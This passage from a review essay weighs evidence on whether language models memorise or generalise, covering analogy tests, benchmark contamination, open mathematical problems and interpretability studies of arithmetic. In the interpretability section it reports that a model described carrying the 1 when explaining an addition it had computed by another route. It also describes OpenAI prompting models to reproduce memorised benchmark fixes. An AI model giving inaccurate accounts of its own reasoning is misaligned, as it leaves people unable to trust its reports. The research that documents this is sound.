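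*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on the task with 80 people from a 2018 study. The table shows the average number of attempts used, first with no preparation and then after working on a lock with the same structure but different positions and colours.

| | No preparation | After a similar lock |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 |
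| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. People found their first solution after about 5 attempts instead of 9. No model clearly improved on the first solution, but Gemini found the second in an average of 1.13 attempts instead of 3.30, and DeepSeek in 5.57 instead of 7.52. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people use a structure from the start, while models can't use it until they have learned which role each lever has in the new lock.

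That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The people had opened the earlier locks themselves, but the models only read a list of their solutions. Practice with the levers could have helped people find a first solution even if they had learned nothing about the structure. Gemini also had less room to improve. With no preparation, it needed only 4.75 attempts to find its first solution, about as many as people needed after practice. Gemini found the second solution almost immediately, which suggests that it did carry the structure over, though later than people did.

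The comparison between the two versions of the lock fits the researchers' account better. People did equally well on both, with 65% finding all three solutions. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time when one lever released three, but only two-thirds of the time when three released one, while Claude tended to do better on the second version. The performance of a learner with a general idea of cause and effect should depend less on the direction.

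### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns letter strings. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and university students problems like this, along with number puzzles, word analogies and stories. On average, GPT-3 outscored the students on the letter strings and number puzzles. Webb and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

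Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material, since the alphabet appears in order so often on the web. In 2024 they gave people and three GPT models the same kinds of problem with the alphabet shuffled. If the new alphabet runs *x l k w b f z t n j*, then *xlkw* changes to *xlkb*, and *fztn* should change to *fztj*. People did about as well as before, but the models' accuracy fell. The models had understood the instructions, since they could mostly name the next letter in the new order when asked directly.

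Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that problems with a shuffled alphabet also require tracking each letter's position, and that language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did. They argue that GPT-4 could identify the analogy but failed to track the letter positions needed to apply it.

Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). On the simple letter strings, the gap remained. On harder ones, people did badly too, even with the normal alphabet. In the number puzzles, replacing the digits with symbols hardly lowered the models' scores, but moving the blank square did. On the stories, the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's. Trouble with counting letters can't explain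 these last two effects. Together, the experiments suggest that the GPT models had some ability to form analogies, but it depended on familiar formats in a way that people's did not. Both sides used models no newer than GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Nouns from invented adjectives

Models and people can also give the same new answer for different reasons. English adjectives become nouns with *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ish* nearly always take *-ness* and those in *-able* nearly always take *-ity*, while those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used these patterns in a 2025 *PNAS* article to test whether a language model applies rules or compares new words with stored ones. They fitted a rule-learning program and an exemplar program to the adjectives in the public training data of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Then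 they compared both programs' predictions for invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", with GPT-J's choices.

For the regular endings, the two programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well, so a test on those endings alone could not distinguish between them. For the variable endings, the exemplar program was much more accurate. GPT-J was also more confident about nouns formed from common adjectives than from rare ones, even when the ending was regular, which would be surprising if it were only applying a rule.

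People's choices also reflected similarity to known words, but people seemed to count each known word once, while GPT-J gave more weight to words that occurred often in its training data. The evidence covers only one older model and a small part of English. It also concerns only behaviour, and a network that stores nothing like separate examples might behave the same way. Still, the evidence shows that a model doesn't need a rule to handle words it has never seen, as Medin and Schaffer's formula had shown for categories.

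### When people match patterns too

These comparisons often assume that people reason from a general model of the situation. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested that assumption with short everyday scenes. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't change the answer, and it shouldn't matter whether the landmark is Chicago or a nearby painting. Yet people scored 64% on questions about compass directions with distant landmarks and 58% with nearby objects.

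Overall, 142 people got 71% of the questions right. Across the types of question, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized model, and many of the other 45 models did badly on the same questions. A second group of 70 people retried questions they had got wrong. They tended to make the same mistakes and even defended them, so people were not just guessing.

Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off some of the models' attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. Switching off the heads most sensitive to details such as "painting" reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than switching off the heads most sensitive to relations such as "north of". They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models is mostly pattern matching. The experiment supports this for models, but the only evidence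 for people is that their answers resemble the models'.

Some of the human answers marked wrong may not be errors. In one question, stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The official answer is that the stew gets colder. Fewer than 1% of people chose it, although 79% did when the question was about coffee. People may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, so the official answer may be wrong. The difference between stew and coffee still shows that content affects people's answers, but perhaps because they use sensible background knowledge. The parallel between people and models is also weaker for the stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and their answers resembled people's less.

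### Patterns that follow the meaning

If people also match patterns, calling what models do "mere pattern matching" doesn't explain what they lack. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) argue that patterns range from words that often occur together to abstract relations, with no sharp boundary between them. They reject the claim that models use only superficial patterns. To test it, they described invented languages in which the right output looks nothing like ordinary text, and gave the models no examples to copy.

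In one test, each of three prompts asked for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for plain English. The second did too, but also listed some letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for the story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

| Model | Plain English | Pairs only mentioned | Pairs to be used |
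|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen (with reasoning) | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs had little effect by itself; nearly all of the effect came from the prompt's instructions for using them. A version of Llama without instruction training hardly used the pairs in any condition. These results rule out an explanation based only on which letters tend to follow which. Templates could still explain them, since "write something using these pieces" is a familiar kind of request. It is harder for templates to explain the results of a translation task that combined new vocabulary, word order and metaphors. In one version, the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models still produced exact translations, though others produced only random strings on that version. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training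 text for pieces of their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. No people took these tests, so while the results show that some models can follow an abstract description, they don't show that models do it as people do.

### Separating competence from slips

Someone can have a concept (competence) and still fail to apply it on a given occasion (performance). The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that human-machine comparisons often confuse competence with performance, because people and machines each work under limits unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers tend to treat a model's mistake as evidence that it lacks the concept, though they readily excuse a person's mistake as a slip.

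Preparing people and models unequally can reverse the result of a test. Earlier researchers had found that language models handled deeply nested sentences less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. When he gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had. His reanalysis also suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment.

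More time, a hint or a tool should make slips rarer, but extra time alone should not supply a missing concept. GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets therefore looks largely like a performance problem, because most of it disappeared when the model could run code. Persistent errors are harder to interpret. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants repeated their mistakes, but the researchers believe that the same people could recognise, on reflection, that turning around doesn't move a painting.

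The evidence that people match patterns comes mostly from familiar scenes, where a quick association usually gives the right answer. Their advantage over the tested models is clearest with shuffled alphabets and altered riddles, where such associations are absent or misleading. The two readings of the evidence are therefore less opposed than they seem, since people may rely on patterns by default and still be better than those models at noticing when a pattern doesn't fit. To test this fairly with riddles, researchers would have to teach people the originals first, give both people and models time to reason, and warn half of each group that some riddles have no trick.

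## Problems whose answers were not in the training data

Researchers can rule out a memorised answer by asking a question whose answer was not in the model's training data. Such questions are hard to find because most public tests end up in training data.

### A leaked programming test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in 2024, and developers widely used it to measure progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it.

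Engineers first re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The hidden tests often required something the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. The flawed problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

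A model can pass a flawed test if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that was not in the problem description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the Django web framework might have added it around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

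OpenAI then gave GPT-5 each problem with its solution and let it spend 15 turns trying to draw details out of three other models. All three reproduced material from some of the problems:

- GPT-5.2 received part of one sentence from a description and named the method that the fix had changed and the exact condition it had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 gave the file, the method and the lines of code that a fix had removed, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.
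- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identifier and gave the corrected rule for valid usernames, with the line numbers of the change.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, so it stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

The exact comments and line numbers are good evidence that these models had memorised some of the fixes. But OpenAI published only examples, not an overall rate, and it did not follow Cooper and colleagues' recommendation to try the same prompts on unseen problems. The models may also have learned the fixes from the projects themselves, since later versions of the software contain the corrected code. If so, removing every copy of the test from the training data would not have removed its answers. When OpenAI ran the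 same search on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### An exam that is all over the web

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 of its questions. They classed 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the top results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The figure measures what was on the web, which may differ from what any particular model trained on.

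The estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 points was calculated rather than measured. It is the product of accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.041).

They also had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions so that the text described the key subject instead of naming it. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The fall fits with memorisation, but the rewording may have made some questions harder. The study's breakdown by subject also gives a different average fall, 11.5 points instead of 7. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing would give 25%. This looks more like a fault in recording its answers than a real score.

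In a third experiment, the models had to restore a missing word in each question, or the text of a missing wrong option. Reddy and Karmakar took success at either as a sign of memorisation and flagged 72.5% of questions on average. This is weak evidence without unseen questions for comparison, because a good reader can guess many missing words from the rest of the sentence. The models restored the wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence, although the other options sometimes make the missing one easy to guess.

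### Newer, hidden and generated tests

One way to keep a test's answers out of a model's training data is to write the test after the model's training cutoff. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of theoretical physics problems, is designed to keep growing with dated problems from newly published papers. Some require deriving a published result, and others change the conditions under which the result holds. But the problems are no longer new to later models that train on them. A model may also be able to solve a new problem with a memorised solution template.

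Another remedy is to keep the questions secret, which protects them from web crawls. But testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Mistakes are common in public tests too, and *SWE-bench Verified* had many even after three experts had reviewed each problem.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that secret tests were about as likely as public ones to be saturated. By this they mean that a test no longer separates the best models. They measured saturation as

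*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculated SE as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. On a test with 10,000 questions, *S* is 0.95 if the best and fifth-best scores are 90% and 89%, and 0.32 if they are 90% and 85%. Of the 60 tests they studied, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7.

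But only four of the 60 tests were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues also compared how saturated the tests were, not how quickly they saturated. And a test can saturate without contamination, since the best models may score alike because they can all do the task. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy to keep a test useful, but it doesn't show that private questions leak.

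The last remedy is to generate new questions for each test. A simple way to do this is to alter old problems. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) had language models write exams about tasks that people do at work. Questions can be generated easily and in unlimited numbers. However, a model writes them from what it learned in training, so they may resemble material that other models have also learned well, and the answer key may contain the model's errors. If a fixed program writes the questions instead, a model can learn the program's template.

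### Problems that nobody had solved

An answer that nobody knew can't have been in the training data, so open research problems are the best test of whether a model can do more than recall answers. Obscure problems can be less reliable tests, because a solution may exist without being widely known. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier.

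An earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have gone unnoticed. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It holds that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it on 20 November 2026 using internal versions of the company's model, Claude.

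Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the approach. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Any model's training data probably includes many failed proofs of the hypothesis, but a copy of one would not have passed the check.

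In theoretical computer science, one of the main results concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method with an exponent of at most 9/4, found by an unreleased OpenAI model. With that exponent, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, so the model was not repeating the prevailing opinion either.

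People seem to have contributed less here than they did for the Riemann hypothesis. The faster method was one of 372 results that OpenAI released in October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said almost all of them came from a single AI agent, a model that can use tools, working from a single prompt. People chose the problems, and outside researchers later re-proved the matrix result.

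djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be found by searching widely, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

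### Old methods in new places

Models can still solve a new problem with methods they remember. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from *Proofs and Prompts*, a website about AI in mathematics, collects mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's October release. In it, Roman Sauer describes his own technique, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that use it, in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that had almost nothing in common.

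Another October result came close to the Riemann hypothesis by ruling out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the 199-page proof introduces a new technique but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Mathematicians work the same way. Sauer remarks that they proverbially have only a few tricks, which they use again and again, yet he called the two solutions "deeply creative". The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credited the release with "clever new ideas" throughout. So the evidence points to both remembered methods and new combinations of them.

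Using a method in an unfamiliar setting takes more than following a solution template, because the solver has to notice that the method applies. If OpenAI's model used Sauer's technique without being pointed towards it, it did what most of Gick and Holyoak's students managed only after a hint. Outsiders can't fully check whether it was pointed towards the technique, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues.

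### Successes and attempts

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model succeeds. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so its 372 results amount to 9% of attempts. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which would be about 6% of attempts. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. The success rate evidently depends heavily on which problems a company chooses and what it counts as a solution.

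Using a list that existed beforehand prevents anyone from selecting only the solved problems afterwards. By August, AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems on a list kept by Epoch AI, according to a reader's comment on Understanding AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses older lists in this way but calls the measure crude. The count by djbinder, 32 problems out of 100, includes problems solved by anyone, after an unknown number of attempts by several companies and many mathematicians. It therefore does not give the chance that a model will solve the next problem it receives.

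A model's success rate matters more for deciding how far to trust it on a new problem than for deciding whether it memorised its answers. A long proof that passes a computer check can't be a lucky guess, so a single one is enough to show that a model can produce an answer it has not seen.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a fixed set of 50 calculations and reported every result. Physicists supplied the problems, whose answers had not been published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Most adapt a calculation from a recent paper, changing its conditions so that the old answer gives no clue to the new one. The table shows how many of the 50 each agent solved, first with web search and then without it.

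| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent took the test only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. GLM's lower score with web search came largely from one early sign error that spread through a group of linked problems.

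Removing web search had little effect, which is the most informative result for this question. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised large parts of that literature. A capable model could derive some of the formulas, but one problem uses the notation of a particular paper, which a person would have to look up and which is too arbitrary to derive. The agents therefore seem to have combined memorised material with a calculation that nobody had published.

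The agents made errors when the second part failed. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. With web search, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Opus used starting values from a related paper instead of those given in the question. It did not make this mistake without web search. The models in *MATH-Perturb* made similar errors when a familiar solution no longer fitted, but here text that the agents could look up had the same effect as remembered text.

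Chandra and colleagues can't exclude leakage, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their own solutions. But several of Astra's correct answers were counted as wrong until the physicists found mistakes in their own solutions. If those solutions had leaked, Astra would probably have repeated the mistakes, so this is some evidence against leakage. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either.

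### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 belongs to the same series as the coloured-grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. Both scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

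The software company MindStudio explains that the adapted setup lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as OpenAI's products normally do. A model that loses its conclusions after every move has to work out the rules again, so much of the 30-point difference probably reflects performance rather than competence. The adaptation also can't explain most of the rise since March, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

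A model can't recall the rules of a game it has never seen, but the games' general format had been public for months by then. Developers could have trained models on similar games, which would produce the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found with reasoning puzzles. According to MindStudio, ARC Prize warned that a near-perfect score is not proof of general intelligence, but called the result a real step forward in interactive reasoning. Testing the same models on unfamiliar tasks in a quite different format would show how far the ability extends.

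### Research without a set question

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In the first round, the best models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that none of the six models in the second round met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

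The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The reuse of ideas is consistent with the results in mathematics, where models also relied largely on existing methods. Reuse alone does not indicate memorisation, since people also build most research plans from existing ideas. It counts against the models here because their results fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff. However, the tasks come from a single organisation, and the grades depend on its own standards.

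The difference from mathematics may lie in the tasks. An open problem has an exact statement to prove, and a proof checker can reject every failed attempt, so a model can try many combinations of known methods and keep the one that works. A research plan has no such check, so the model has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness in physics. In their experience, agents that have to suggest new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are slow to replace a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting.

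## Evidence from inside the model

A correct answer to a new problem shows that a model did not simply look the answer up, but it does not show how the model found it. Researchers who have the model's parameters can examine the computation directly. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer takes as input and adds to. Each layer has attention heads and thousands of neurons, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the list. The model uses the list after the last layer to predict the next token.

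Researchers have three main ways of studying how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict something from the model's activations, such as the right answer to a sum. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. In ablation, they switch off or overwrite a component and see which answers change, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed the key frequencies from a network that had learned clock arithmetic. In circuit tracing, they map which components influence which others as the model produces its answer.

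### Sorting a model's weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to separate memorised text from general ability without a list of what the model had memorised. They started from loss curvature, which is how sharply the model's error (the loss) rises when its parameters (or weights) move in some direction. The matrix *H* in influence functions describes the same quantity.

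Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a stored detail depends on exact parameter values and a small shift spoils it. When curvature is averaged over many examples, however, directions that store a single memory are flatter than directions that many examples share. Suppose that one direction serves a grammatical rule used by all 1,000 passages in a sample, with a curvature of 1 for each, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction stores a single passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is only 0.1.

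To estimate the curvature, Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the activations *a* that enter the weight matrix and the gradients *g* at its output, which describe how the loss would change if the output changed.
2. Average these into two matrices, *A* = E[*aa*ᵀ] and *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ]. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each matrix and their strengths (eigenvalues).
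3. Pair every direction of *G* with every direction of *A*. Each pair defines one component of the weight matrix, and its curvature is roughly the product of the two strengths.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

If the strengths are 5 and 1 in one matrix and 4 and 1 in the other, the four pairs have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first pair accounts for 20/30, or 67%, of the total. A threshold of 60%, which the researchers used for language models, would keep that pair and delete the other three.

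They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a smaller relative of the model that Cooper and colleagues tested. Before deleting anything, they compared its activations on passages it could recite with those on other text. In layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to the memorised passages, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Both kinds of text therefore activate both sets of directions, but to different degrees.

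The researchers then deleted the flat components from parts of layers 23 to 25. This cut the share of a set of memorised web passages that the model could recite from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share of famous quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which needs a list of passages to forget, cut recitation to 6.0% on similar web passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations. But the curvature edit also raised the model's uncertainty about ordinary text, from the equivalent of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens to choosing among 23.

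Two details weaken the case that curvature is what distinguishes memorisation. A simpler edit, which removes the smallest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature, did about as well on this model (3.0% and 17.5%). The researchers also counted a passage as memorised whenever the model completed it exactly, without the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend. One passage they print is a list of numbers that mostly rise in steps of ten, which a model could partly continue by counting.

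The effects on other tasks were uneven. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept, with one example of each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Share of score kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Facts, with the source in the prompt | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
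| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Web passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |

The two TriviaQA results are the most informative, because the task is the same and only the need to remember facts differs. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for questions about companies' chief executives but hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city.

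The apparent gains in logic deserve less weight. In Merullo and colleagues' example of improved reasoning, the edited model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". It split the expression in the wrong place and then wrongly judged "False or not (True)" to be true, but still reached the right answer.

### Why arithmetic suffers as recall does

The edit reduced arithmetic performance more than factual recall, although the method does not specifically target arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 80 and 160 and gave the total as 260. The edited model used the same method and wrote the same working, but got the final sum wrong, giving 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

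Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need components that few other tasks use. Their method can't distinguish these explanations, because it sorts components by how widely the model uses them. Even a component that carries digits, which follows a general rule, would look flat if only one passage in 1,000 contained a sum. Measuring curvature again on text full of varied sums could help distinguish them. Components that serve a general rule for adding should then look sharp, while those that store single sums should stay flat.

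Another way to tell memorisation from conceptual generalisation is to examine how models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with public parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B. They gave the model short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different sum, such as 21 + 17, to see whether the answer changed. The circuit of components they found accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on sums that it got right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for any one operation.

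Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Such a neuron can't solve 226 − 68 by itself, but several together can. If a second neuron raises the probability of answers ending in 8, the numbers that both make more probable are 158, 168 and 178. If a third does the same for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 is made more probable by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

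They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type's pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The drop was only partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer. On sums the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave a weaker combined push towards the right answer, even though there were slightly more of them. In saved versions of another model, Pythia 6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign of an earlier mechanism that they replaced.

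This would explain the damage that Merullo and colleagues caused. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is of little use for most text, so the components it depends on should look flat on average. The edited model's answer of 220 has the right first and last digits, which might happen if some partial rules survived and others did not, but a single error doesn't prove this.

### Rough size and last digit

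*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more organised process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers use a method set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It relies on a replacement model, a second network that imitates the original but has "features" in place of neurons. A feature is inactive most of the time and often responds to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers trace which features drive which others, then suppress some of them in the original model to check the result.

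Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature for "6 plus 9" that leads to "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95. The model has in effect memorised the table of single-digit sums, as children do for the carrying procedure, but it doesn't carry. Yet when asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of whether it recalled or calculated the answer.

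The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume belongs to 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and the feature was active at that point. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. The same entry from a memorised table therefore works in settings that have almost nothing in common on the surface, which is what conceptual generalisation requires.

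The two accounts of addition are more alike than their names suggest. In both, the model combines partial rules about ranges and digits, each of which narrows down the answer but could not produce it alone. The accounts differ mainly in how much order the researchers see in these rules. Nikankin and colleagues sorted individual neurons into types and found an unordered collection, while Lindsey and colleagues grouped features into two paths with distinct functions. The two teams used different models and units of analysis, so the disagreement may come from the methods as much as from the models.

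Subhash Kantamneni's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a third account, in which models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a version of the angle-adding procedure from clock arithmetic. This may describe some of the same behaviour in other terms. Position along a helix gives a number's rough size, and a circle that repeats every ten numbers would give its last digit. Merullo and colleagues mention this work as a reason not to assume that the flat directions contain only memories and narrow tricks, since they could also hold a precise structure like the helix.

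These mechanisms come closest to the rule limited to a range described earlier. None of them is a table of whole sums or the general procedure taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number of up to three digits as one token, and they caution that models reading one digit at a time might add differently.

### A wrong answer built on the right one

If memory and calculation share components, a memorised answer might depend on the calculation that it contradicts. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this by training a small four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. One wrong example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). Every digit of each wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so the model could produce the wrong answer only by memorising it.

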